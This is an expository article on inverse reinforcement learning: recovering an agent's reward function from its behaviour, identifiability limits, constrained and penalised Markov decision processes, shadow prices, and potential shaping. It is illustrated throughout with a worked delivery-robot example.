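# Inverse reinforcement learning for agents with constrained or penalised objectives

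## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the largest expected total reward. Most of the theory of IRL was developed for agents that are free to do whatever their reward favours. Many agents of practical interest are constrained, such as drivers who must keep to speed limits and factory robots that must stay out of certain zones, so their behaviour reflects both the reward and the limits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most work on IRL did not explicitly account for such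 safety limits.

### The forward problem

The usual model of the agent is a Markov decision process. For a robot that delivers parcels in a small town, the *states* are the places where it can be, the *actions* are the turns it can take there, and the *transition law* gives the probability of each next state for every pair of state and action. The next state can be uncertain because a lorry sometimes blocks a junction and the robot has to wait. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The *reward function* $r(s,a)$ gives the number the robot receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

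Much of the mathematics becomes simpler with one further quantity, the *occupancy measure*, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. The expected reward of a policy, on the same scale, is then a plain weighted sum,

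$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

and an agent behaves optimally when no other policy has a higher $J$. Nothing is lost in passing from the policy to its occupancy measure, at least in the states that the agent visits: dividing $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives back the probability of each action there.

Suppose the town has two routes from the depot to the customer. Market Street is one block long and River Road is two. After the delivery the robot parks and receives nothing more. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no lorries, the two routes have these occupancies:

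| Route | Depot | Market Street | River Road, block 1 | River Road, block 2 | Customer | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Street | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.729 |
| River Road | 0.100 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.656 |

If the delivery is worth 10 and everything else is worth 0, the expected reward is 0.81 for Market Street and 0.73 for River Road, so the robot should take Market Street.

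### The inverse problem

An observer who does not know the reward watches the robot take River Road every time. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the observer's task generally as finding the reward function that best explains either the agent's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given the decision process without its reward. In the strict version, which most of the theory uses, the observed policy must be optimal for the reward.

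For the robot this comes down to one comparison. Write $r_M$ for the reward on Market Street, $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two blocks of River Road, and $r_C$ for the delivery. River Road is optimal when its row of the table, multiplied by the rewards, comes to at least as much as the other row. Cancelling the depot and dividing by 0.09 leaves

$$r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 - r_M \;\ge\; 0.09\,r_C .$$

If the delivery is worth 10 and the blocks on River Road are neutral, the robot's choice of route implies $r_M \le -0.9$, so the observer may conclude that Market Street has a low reward. But the choice is equally consistent with a neutral Market Street and a positive reward on River Road, $r_1 = 1$. It is also consistent with $r_C = -10$ and zeros everywhere else, in which case the robot takes the longer route to delay arriving.

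Control engineers studied inverse reinforcement learning long before it had that name. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 asked when a given linear controller is optimal for some cost function, and answered this for linear systems with a single input and a single output. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the question for learning agents in general, partly to model people and animals, whose rewards nobody can simply write down. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithms. These covered a reward stored as a table over finitely many states, a reward built from features over a possibly infinite set of states, and the more realistic case in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. Bagnell prefers the older name,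 inverse optimal control, because the observer normally knows the transition law, whereas in reinforcement learning it is unknown.

### Ng and Russell's inequalities

Ng and Russell's basic result extends the comparison of two routes to any finite decision process. Let the reward depend on the state alone, and label the actions so that the observed policy picks $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ holds the probabilities of the next state under action $a$. The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in a few lines of lecture slides, starts from the value $V(s)$ of each state, meaning the expected discounted reward from there on under the observed policy. Values satisfy $V = r + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, and therefore

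$$V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} r .$$

The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. Taking some other action $a$ once, and following the policy afterwards, must be worth no more than taking $a_1$. The reward of the present state appears on both sides of that comparison and drops out, which leaves $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$. Substituting for $V$ gives

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}\,r \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a \ne a_1,$$

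one inequality for each state and each alternative action. The condition is both necessary and sufficient: a reward explains the policy if and only if it satisfies all of them.

If $r = 0$, the left-hand side is zero for every policy. The all-zero reward therefore explains any behaviour, because every policy is optimal when there is nothing to gain or lose. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this solution degenerate and of no practical use for that reason. A constant reward also makes the left-hand side zero, because all states are then equally valuable and each row of $P_a$ sums to one. Beyond these trivial cases, any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, as is the sum of any two solutions, so the solutions form a cone.

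More data will not shrink the set of rewards that satisfy the inequalities, because the inequalities already assume that the observer knows the policy and the transition law perfectly. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with noticing this in 1998. *Identifiability* is how far unlimited data can narrow down the reward, which is not very far for an agent that is simply optimal.

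### Choosing among the remaining rewards

A practical algorithm has to return something, and three families of methods differ in how they choose.

Margin methods choose the reward under which the observed behaviour most clearly outperforms the alternatives. Ng and Russell sum the gap between the observed action and the next best one over all states, then maximise that sum minus a multiple of the reward's total absolute size, with a cap on each entry. The subtracted term favours simple rewards with many zeros, but if its weight is too large, the solution is the all-zero reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) analyses how to set the weight to avoid this. Komanduru and Honorio exclude the zero reward directly by requiring the left-hand side of every inequality to be at least 1, then take the smallest reward that meets this requirement. Their method works only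 if some reward makes the observed policy strictly best, and it works badly when the policy is best by only a small margin, because the number of observations their guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the margin.

Bayesian methods start with a prior probability for each candidate reward and raise the probability of those under which the observed actions would have been valuable. In the resulting distribution over rewards, the all-zero reward has low probability because it makes every action equally likely and so predicts the observed actions no better than any others.

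*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum-entropy methods, which treat the agent as noisy. The probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward, and the observer picks the reward function that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. The paper applied the method to drivers' choice of routes. In Bagnell's description, each road segment has dozens or hundreds of features, such as travel time, toll and whether it has a guarded left turn, and the method learns a weight for each. The learned weights reproduced drivers' habit of going out of their way to avoid tolls and unguarded left turns.

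*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends margin methods where one reward is clearly better than the alternatives, and maximum entropy in some of the cases where none is. The advice is sensible, but the choice of method adds only a preference among rewards or an assumption about how the agent errs, not evidence about the agent. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the set of all rewards compatible with a policy the "feasible set". This set has more than one member whether the observer models the agent as optimal or as noisy in the maximum-entropy or Bayesian sense. For instance, it always contains rewards that differ by potential shaping, a change to the reward whose effects cancel along every path.

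### Copying the behaviour or recovering the reward

An observer who only wants a second robot to behave like the first may not need the reward. *Imitation learning* tries to learn the policy directly. Its simplest form treats the record as a list of state-action pairs and fits a function that predicts the action from the state.

When a program learns by copying a person's actions, its mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Bagnell gives the example of a program that learns to steer a car in a video game from a person's driving. Sooner or later it steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the edge of the road. The program then sees images that hardly occur in the person's record, so it errs again. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per decision, the number of mistakes over $T$ decisions can grow like $T^2\varepsilon$ rather than the hoped-for $T\varepsilon$. The program failed three or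 four times a lap, and no amount of extra data brought this down to zero. Failures fell almost to zero, without recovering a reward, when the program drove and the person supplied the correct steering for the situations it got into.

An intermediate approach uses a reward as a tool without requiring it to be the right one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's expected reward is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, so a learner whose totals match the expert's gets the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance, although they note that it may never find the expert's reward.

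The reason to recover the reward, rather than only copy the behaviour, is that the reward still applies when the surroundings change. A policy is a list of responses to one particular town. If the council digs up River Road, "turn into River Road at the depot" is useless, and the policy contains no alternative. The reward does not depend on the transition law, so the robot can use it to plan again on the new map. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give this as the main motivation for IRL, calling the reward the most succinct and transferable description of the task. Arora and Doshi add that even a different level of noise in the transitions can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays as good as before. They cite a well-known case in which researchers used IRL to learn an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward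 to teach a remotely controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

The ambiguity starts to matter when the observer transfers the recovered reward to a new environment. In the old town, $r_M = -2$ with a delivery worth 10 and $r_C = -10$ with zeros elsewhere both lead the robot to take River Road. If a canal path opens, four blocks long and with no reward of its own, the robot stays on River Road under the first reward but takes the canal path under the second, which delays the delivery further. The inverse learning error, a common measure for IRL methods, would not have revealed this difference beforehand. As Arora and Doshi define it, it compares the agent's policy with the policy that the recovered reward leads to, and measures both by the true reward. The two policies are the same in the old town, so the error is zero for either candidate.

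### When the agent is not free to choose

All of this assumes that the robot could have driven down Market Street. Suppose the town bars delivery robots from it. The robot then takes River Road because it is the only open route, and its reward for Market Street could be $-2$, 0, or $+5$. If a delivery is worth 10 and River Road is neutral, an observer who doesn't know about the ban will use Ng and Russell's inequalities to compare River Road with a route the robot could not take, and conclude that $r_M \le -0.9$.

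Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Many methods in the field avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows the reward and only has to infer the constraints. That assumption doesn't help an observer who is trying to infer the reward, and mistaking a constraint for a preference leads to wrong predictions when the rules change. Suppose a robot takes River Road while the town bans robots from Market Street. If the town lifts the ban, the robot will switch to Market Street if it was only obeying the rule, but will stay on River Road if its reward function penalises Market Street.

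## Constraints and penalties as descriptions of an agent

A ban on Market Street is the simplest kind of limit. A town might instead accept some robot traffic there as long as the total stays low, or charge a fee for each trip. The standard model for limits on totals is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It adds a *cost function* $c(s,a)$ and a *threshold* $b$ to the ordinary decision process. A policy's expected cost has the same form as its expected reward,

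$$B(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

and the agent maximises $J(\pi)$ over the policies with $B(\pi)\le b$. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own threshold, but one is enough for most purposes here.

### Four kinds of limit

Let the cost be 1 on Market Street and 0 everywhere else. The table of occupancies then gives $B=0.09$ for a robot that always takes Market Street and $B=0$ for one that always takes River Road. As before, the delivery is worth 10 and the streets are neutral, so a robot without a limit takes Market Street.

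A *hard constraint* rules out individual actions. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that it is a special case of the CMDP. If costs are never negative and the threshold is zero, the agent can never do anything that has a cost. With a threshold above zero, the constraint applies only to the expected total cost. If $b=0.03$, the robot may take Market Street on a third of its trips, and no single trip breaks the rule. Baert and colleagues call this a soft constraint, although other writers use "soft" only for penalties.

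An agent with a *fixed linear penalty* maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda B(\pi)$ for some fixed weight $\lambda$, with no threshold on cost. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that engineers who train neural networks rely on such penalties too often. The weight sets how much reward the agent will give up to reduce cost by one unit, but engineers can't tell from it what level of cost will result. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer needs seven full training runs to find a penalty weight that sets half of a network's parameters to zero.

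A *quadratic penalty* does include the threshold $b$. In *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021) study agents that maximise $J(\pi)-\lambda(B(\pi)-b)^2$. This penalises a cost below the threshold as much as one equally far above it, so strictly it describes an agent with a target rather than a limit. Krishnamurthy and Yin can use it for a limit because they assume that the constraint is *active* at the best policy, meaning that $B=b$. Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties on the violation itself from their criticism and regard them as a sound way to solve constrained problems.

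The four descriptions lead to different behaviour in the town:

| Description | The robot maximises | Share of trips on Market Street |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | $J$, without Market Street | none |
| Constraint on expected cost, $b=0.03$ | $J$ subject to $B\le 0.03$ | one third |
| Linear penalty | $J-\lambda B$ | all if $\lambda<0.9$, none if $\lambda>0.9$ |
| Quadratic penalty, $b=0.03$, large $\lambda$ | $J-\lambda(B-0.03)^2$ | slightly over one third |

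No weight in the third row makes a one-third share of trips the robot's only optimal choice. At exactly $\lambda=0.9$, the two routes are equally good, so the robot can divide its trips between them in any proportion.

### A linear programme

The constrained problem is awkward to solve by searching directly over policies. Krishnamurthy and Yin plot a small example with two states and two actions in which the policies that respect the limit form a non-convex region, so averaging the action probabilities of two permitted policies can break the limit. They warn that simple gradient methods may therefore miss the best policy.

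Occupancy measures remove the difficulty, because $J$ and $B$ are both plain weighted sums of $\mu$. It only remains to say which lists of numbers are the occupancy measure of some policy. If $\nu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$ and $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the transition law, the whole problem becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le b,\\
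& \sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is a balance of flows: each state's time share is the sum of a contribution from trips that start there and a contribution from arrivals out of other states, discounted by one step. For example, Market Street's 0.090 is 0.9 times the depot's 0.100. The problem is a linear programme, so any weighted average of two feasible occupancy measures is also feasible. One third of the Market Street row plus two thirds of the River Road row gives $B=0.03$ and $J=0.756$, the best the robot can do under that threshold.

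### The shadow price

The usual way to analyse such a problem is to replace the limit with a price. The *Lagrangian* is

$$L(\pi,\xi)=J(\pi)-\xi\,\bigl(B(\pi)-b\bigr),\qquad \xi\ge 0.$$

Suppose the agent chooses $\pi$ to maximise $L$, and an opponent then chooses $\xi$ to minimise it. If the policy exceeds the threshold, the opponent can lower $L$ without limit by raising $\xi$. If the policy stays within the threshold, the opponent can do no better than set $\xi=0$, which leaves $L=J$. The agent's best choice therefore solves the constrained problem.

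For a linear programme, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first, a property known as strong duality. There is therefore a fixed multiplier $\xi$ at which the constrained optimum is one of the policies that maximise $L$. This still holds when the problem is written in action probabilities, because doing so relabels the policies without changing their rewards or costs. So as long as the agent can choose any random policy, the "duality gap" that Krishnamurthy and Yin attribute to the lack of convexity cannot arise.

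The same price appears in the slopes of $J$ and $B$. Let the policy depend on parameters $\theta$ that can move freely in every direction, and suppose the constraint is active at the optimum. No small change of $\theta$ can then raise $J$ while lowering $B$, since it would lead to a better policy that respects the limit. If the gradients of $J$ and $B$ pointed in different directions, such a change would exist. They must therefore point the same way, unless the gradient of $J$ is zero. If the constraint has slack, every small change is permitted, and the gradient of $J$ must be zero. Together these give the optimality conditions, usually named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker:

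$$\nabla_\theta J=\xi\,\nabla_\theta B,\qquad \xi\ge 0,\qquad B\le b,\qquad \xi\,(B-b)=0.$$

The last equation means that $\xi$ is zero when there is slack. The conditions assume that the gradient of $B$ is not zero at the boundary. They are necessary for an optimum, but a policy that is only locally best can satisfy them too.

The multiplier $\xi$ is the *shadow price* of the constraint, meaning the reward the agent gains per unit of extra cost it is allowed. If the threshold loosens by a small amount $db$ and the agent adjusts its parameters by $d\theta$ to use up the extra room, its reward rises by $\nabla_\theta J\cdot d\theta=\xi\,\nabla_\theta B\cdot d\theta=\xi\,db$.

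In the town, moving every trip from River Road to Market Street raises $J$ from 0.729 to 0.810 and $B$ from 0 to 0.09. The shadow price is therefore $0.081/0.09=0.9$ for any threshold $b$ between 0 and 0.09. It falls to zero once $b$ exceeds 0.09, because the limit no longer restricts the robot. This matches the observer's inequality in the previous section, where River Road became the better route once the reward on Market Street fell to $-0.9$. The price also depends on the map. If River Road grew to three blocks, the detour would lose more reward and the shadow price would rise to 1.71, with the threshold unchanged. A robot with the limit would still take Market Street on a third of its trips, whereas a robot with a fixed penalty of 0.9 would take it on every trip.

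Ramirez and colleagues use the Lagrangian method to illustrate how constrained training can work. The method finds the penalty multiplier by adjustment, raising it while the constraint is violated and lowering it, though never below zero, while there is slack. A fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier never changes. In this sense, a constrained agent is one whose penalty adapts to the threshold.

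### Why constrained agents randomise

An ordinary decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the robot with $b=0.03$ has to divide its trips between two routes. Krishnamurthy and Yin quote the general result from Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs that, with one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. That policy is a mixture of two deterministic policies that differ only in that state.

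If a linear programme has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints, not counting the requirement that the variables be non-negative. With $n$ states there are $n$ flow equations and one limit on cost, so at most $n+1$ state-action pairs need a positive share of time. If the agent visits every state, each state uses at least one of these pairs. That leaves at most one extra pair, so at most one state needs two actions.

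The penalised objective leads to the same conclusion. The constrained optimum maximises $J-\xi B$, which is the objective of an unconstrained agent with reward $r-\xi c$. Such an agent uses two actions in the same state only if they are equally good. At the depot, Market Street brings 0.810 minus a penalty of $0.9\times0.09$, which is 0.729, the same as River Road. The penalty makes the robot indifferent between the two routes, and the threshold then determines how often it takes each.

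An optimal policy may need more randomness as constraints are added, but only in proportion to their number. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages, $K$ constraints never require randomising in more than $K$ states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that, for discounted totals, an optimal policy needs at most one extra action per constraint. The first paper also shows that, for long-run averages with a single constraint, rotating between actions in a fixed pattern without randomising is also optimal. For example, a robot might take Market Street on every third delivery.

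The best policy under a constraint also depends on where the agent is likely to start. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) illustrates this with two states, left and right, and an agent that cares only about its first step. Moving from left to right earns a reward but uses one unit of a budget, while starting on the right adds one unit. On average, the agent may not use more budget than it gains. If it starts on the left 80% of the time, it should stay there with probability 0.75, but if it starts there 60% of the time, that probability falls to one third. The reward and the decision are the same in both cases, but the limit applies to the average over all starts, so starting on the right more often leaves more budget for moves from the left. Without constraints, the starting probabilities would not matter, because there is always a policy that is best from every start.

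### When a penalty can replace a constraint

The same post discusses a narrow reading of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, on which a single reward function suffices for any problem one might give an agent. Constrained problems look like an exception, and the post calls "seriously flawed" the argument that they can be handled by computing the shadow price $\xi$ and giving an unconstrained agent the reward $r-\xi c$. The constrained optimum does maximise this new reward, but when that optimum is random, so do other policies, including deterministic ones that either break the limit or leave part of the allowance unused.

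Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a minimal example. An agent in a single state has two actions with rewards 0 and 1, and may take the second with probability at most 3/4. Its best policy is $(1/4,3/4)$ and the shadow price is 1. Subtracting the shadow price from the second action's reward makes both actions worth 0, so every policy is optimal, including always taking the second action, which the constraint forbids. The blog post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays all three moves with equal probability, Alice's expected result is the same whatever she does, but if he changed his play, he could exploit any strategy of hers except an equal mixture.

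The ties disappear if the agent has a reason to prefer one mixture over another. A *regulariser* $f$ supplies one. It is a convex penalty on the policy itself, and the agent maximises $J-f$ instead of $J$. The most common choice is negative entropy with a weight $\beta$, which penalises policies that put nearly all their probability on one action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if a regulariser is strictly convex in the policy, it is also strictly convex in the occupancy measure, so the constrained problem has exactly one solution. Their Proposition 3.4 then states that

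$$\mathrm{RL}_{\text{constrained}}(r)=\mathrm{RL}_{\text{free}}(r-\xi c),$$

where each side stands for the set of optimal occupancy measures, with or without the constraint. In other words, the constrained agent behaves exactly like an unconstrained agent with reward $r-\xi c$.

The proof uses strong duality. The constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian with multiplier $\xi$, where $J-f$ replaces $J$. This Lagrangian differs from the unconstrained agent's objective only by the constant $\xi b$. It is strictly concave, so it has a single maximiser, and the two agents must have the same optimum. Without strict convexity, the maximiser may not be unique, and the proof shows only that the left-hand set lies inside the right-hand one. With entropy, Baert and colleagues derive the usual optimal policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$. Here $Q$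 is the long-run value of the action, and the costs enter it only as a deduction from the reward.

The proposition also requires a policy that takes every action with positive probability and still keeps to the limit, which is known as Slater's condition. An outright ban on an action does not meet this condition. An agent with an entropy regulariser takes every action with positive probability under any finite penalty, so no such penalty will keep it off Market Street entirely. To represent a ban, the observer would have to delete the action from the model.

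Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for convex problems in general, but show that no penalty weight works for the nonconvex problem of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a threshold between 0 and 1. The solution lies inside the interval, but every penalty weight puts the minimum at one end or the other. Decision processes avoid this failure because agents can randomise, which makes the set of achievable occupancy measures convex. The equivalence is no longer guaranteed for a robot that must commit to one route in advance.

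### A capped action, worked forwards

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main example is small enough to solve by hand. There is again one state with two actions, but the rewards are now 0 and 2, and the agent has an entropy regulariser with $\beta=1$. With one state, the occupancy measure is the policy itself. If $p$ is the probability of the second action, the agent maximises

$$2p-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

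The slope of this expression is $2-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Without a cap, the agent chooses the $p$ that makes the slope zero. The odds $p/(1-p)$ are then $e^2$, which gives the policy $(0.12,0.88)$.

Now cap the second action at $3/4$, so that $c=(0,1)$ and $b=3/4$. The expression is still rising at $p=3/4$, so the agent goes up to the cap and stops, and the policy is $(1/4,3/4)$. The odds there are 3 to 1. The slope at that point is the shadow price:

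$$\xi=2-\ln 3\approx 0.90.$$

(It is a coincidence that this is so close to the price on Market Street.) With a regulariser, the shadow price measures the gain in the whole objective, including entropy. Raising the cap to 0.76 adds 0.02 to the expected reward but only about 0.0087 to the objective, because the policy loses some entropy.

Replacing the cap with a penalty of $2-\ln 3\approx 0.90$ on the second action confirms the equivalence. The rewards become 0 and $2-(2-\ln 3)=\ln 3$, so an unconstrained agent with entropy weight 1 chooses the second action with odds $e^{\ln 3}=3$, which again gives the policy $(1/4,3/4)$. No record of the agent's choices, however long, can therefore distinguish the cap from the penalty. Many other rewards would also produce the same choices under the cap, because an agent with a stronger preference for the second action would still choose it with probability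 $3/4$.

The match holds only while the cap stays at $3/4$:

| Cap on the second action | Probability for the capped agent | Shadow price | Probability for an agent with a fixed charge of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.59 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| none | 0.88 | 0 | 0.75 |

As the threshold changes, the capped agent's behaviour changes with it until the constraint goes slack, and its shadow price changes too. The penalised agent keeps the old shadow price. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore advise against ignoring the constraint and recovering $r-\xi c$ with ordinary IRL. That approach needs candidate rewards flexible enough to reproduce the constraint's effect, and rewards built from a few features may not be. Even a perfect fit would include the shadow price for the old threshold. In the example, an observer who took $(0,\ln 3)$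 for the agent's reward would expect it to keep choosing the second action 75% of the time without the cap, when it would actually do so 88% of the time.

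## Recovering the reward of an agent with an entropy or KL penalty

An agent with an entropy regulariser reveals more about its reward than a strictly optimal one. Without a cap, the agent in the last example takes the second action with odds of $e^2$ to 1, or about 88% of the time. An observer who knows that the entropy weight $\beta$ is 1 can infer from these odds that the second reward is exactly 2 higher than the first. A strictly optimal agent would take the second action every time, whether the difference was 2 or 0.02.

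The observer learns only the difference between the rewards, because rewards of 5 and 7 would produce the same odds. With many states, the odds in one state depend both on the immediate rewards and on where each action leads. No record of the agent's choices in a single environment can fully separate these two effects. The exact form of this ambiguity comes from earlier work on helping agents learn faster.

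### Potential shaping

Designers sometimes add extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns, and a badly chosen addition can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of addition that never does. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

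$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the reward depends only on $s$ and $a$, the added term is the average of this change over the possible next states.

In the delivery robot's town, let the depot have potential 5, Market Street 4 and every other place 0, with $\gamma=0.9$ as before. Turning from the depot into Market Street then adds $0.9\times4-5=-1.4$. Driving on to the customer adds $-4$, which discounting by one step reduces to $-3.6$. The total for the trip is $-5$. On River Road, the first move adds $-5$ and the later ones add nothing, so the total is again $-5$. Market Street's potential has dropped out, because the robot gains 3.6 on entering the street and loses 3.6 on leaving it. On any path from $s_0$ to $s_T$, all the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way:

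$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The parked robot has potential 0, so every trip loses $\Phi(s_0)$, which the robot cannot influence.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting. The additions to the reward around any closed loop must sum to zero, or a robot could collect a bonus each time it drove round the block. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the decision process.

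### From the policy back to the reward

To see how shaping enters the inverse problem, start with the agent's choice in a single state. Let $V(s)$ be the most the agent can obtain from $s$ onwards, counting both its reward and $\beta$ times the entropy of its choices. The long-run value of an action is then

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The agent picks action probabilities $p(a)$, adding up to one, that maximise

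$$\sum_a p(a)\,\bigl[Q(s,a)-\beta\log p(a)\bigr].$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing. The derivative $Q(s,a)-\beta\log p(a)-\beta$ is therefore the same for every action, and $\beta\log p(a)$ equals $Q(s,a)$ minus a constant. Putting this back into the sum shows that the constant is $V(s)$ itself. The result is the *softmax* policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta}\right).$$

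A larger $\beta$ makes the probabilities more equal. Taking logarithms and writing out $Q$ gives

$$\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the reward after potential shaping, with $V$ as the potential. Solving for the reward,

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s').$$

So the reward equals $\beta\log\pi$ plus a shaping term. An observer with a long enough record can estimate $\pi$ to any accuracy, but cannot observe $V$. econirl's *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a page of software documentation, therefore warns against treating an action's log-probability as its reward. The log-probability measures the action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the agent's overall prospects in that state.

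The robot only has a choice at the depot. With neutral streets, a delivery worth 10 and $\beta=1$, the long-run value of Market Street is 0.81 higher than that of River Road, so the robot takes it on 69% of its trips. An observer who sees those trips can write

$$r_M-r_1-0.9\,r_2+0.09\,r_C=\frac{\beta}{0.9}\log\frac{\pi(\text{Market Street})}{\pi(\text{River Road})}=0.9 .$$

This is Ng and Russell's comparison of the two routes again, but as an equation instead of an inequality. This single equation does not determine how the 0.9 divides among the four rewards.

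### What the policy leaves open

Cao and colleagues prove that potential shaping accounts for all of the remaining ambiguity. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward then makes that policy optimal for an entropy-regularised agent and also makes $v$ its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

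The derivation above already shows that no other reward will do. The proof also has to show that an agent with this reward would really have the values $v$, and not some other values $V$. Let $g=(V-v)/\beta$ be the scaled difference. Inserting the reward into the expression for $V$ gives

$$e^{g(s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\exp\Bigl(\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')\Bigr).$$

In the state where $g$ is smallest, the right-hand side is at least $e^{\gamma\min g}$. So $\min g\ge\gamma\min g$, and since $\gamma<1$, the minimum cannot be negative. The same reasoning in the state where $g$ is largest shows that the maximum cannot be positive, so $g$ is zero everywhere.

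Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves $n$ degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state. The robot's town has six states, and only the depot offers two actions, so the reward has seven entries. The robot's policy has one independent probability, which leaves six degrees of freedom.

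An algorithm that returns a single reward has therefore chosen a $v$, explicitly or implicitly. Some maximum-entropy methods take the probability of an action to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. According to Cao and colleagues, this amounts to choosing a constant $v$, as if the agent were short-sighted. Other methods penalise the size of the reward. This singles out one reward, but econirl treats it as a product of the penalty, not as the agent's identified reward.

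In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) classify sources of data by their *invariances*, the changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged. They let the reward depend on the next state too, which adds a second ambiguity for entropy-regularised agents. Suppose a lorry blocks the junction on one trip in four. Raising the robot's reward by 3 when the way is blocked and lowering it by 1 when it is clear does not change its average reward, so its behaviour stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call such a change *redistribution*. They prove that an entropy-regularised policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. If the reward depends only on state and action, redistribution is impossible, and the result agrees with Cao and colleagues' theorem.

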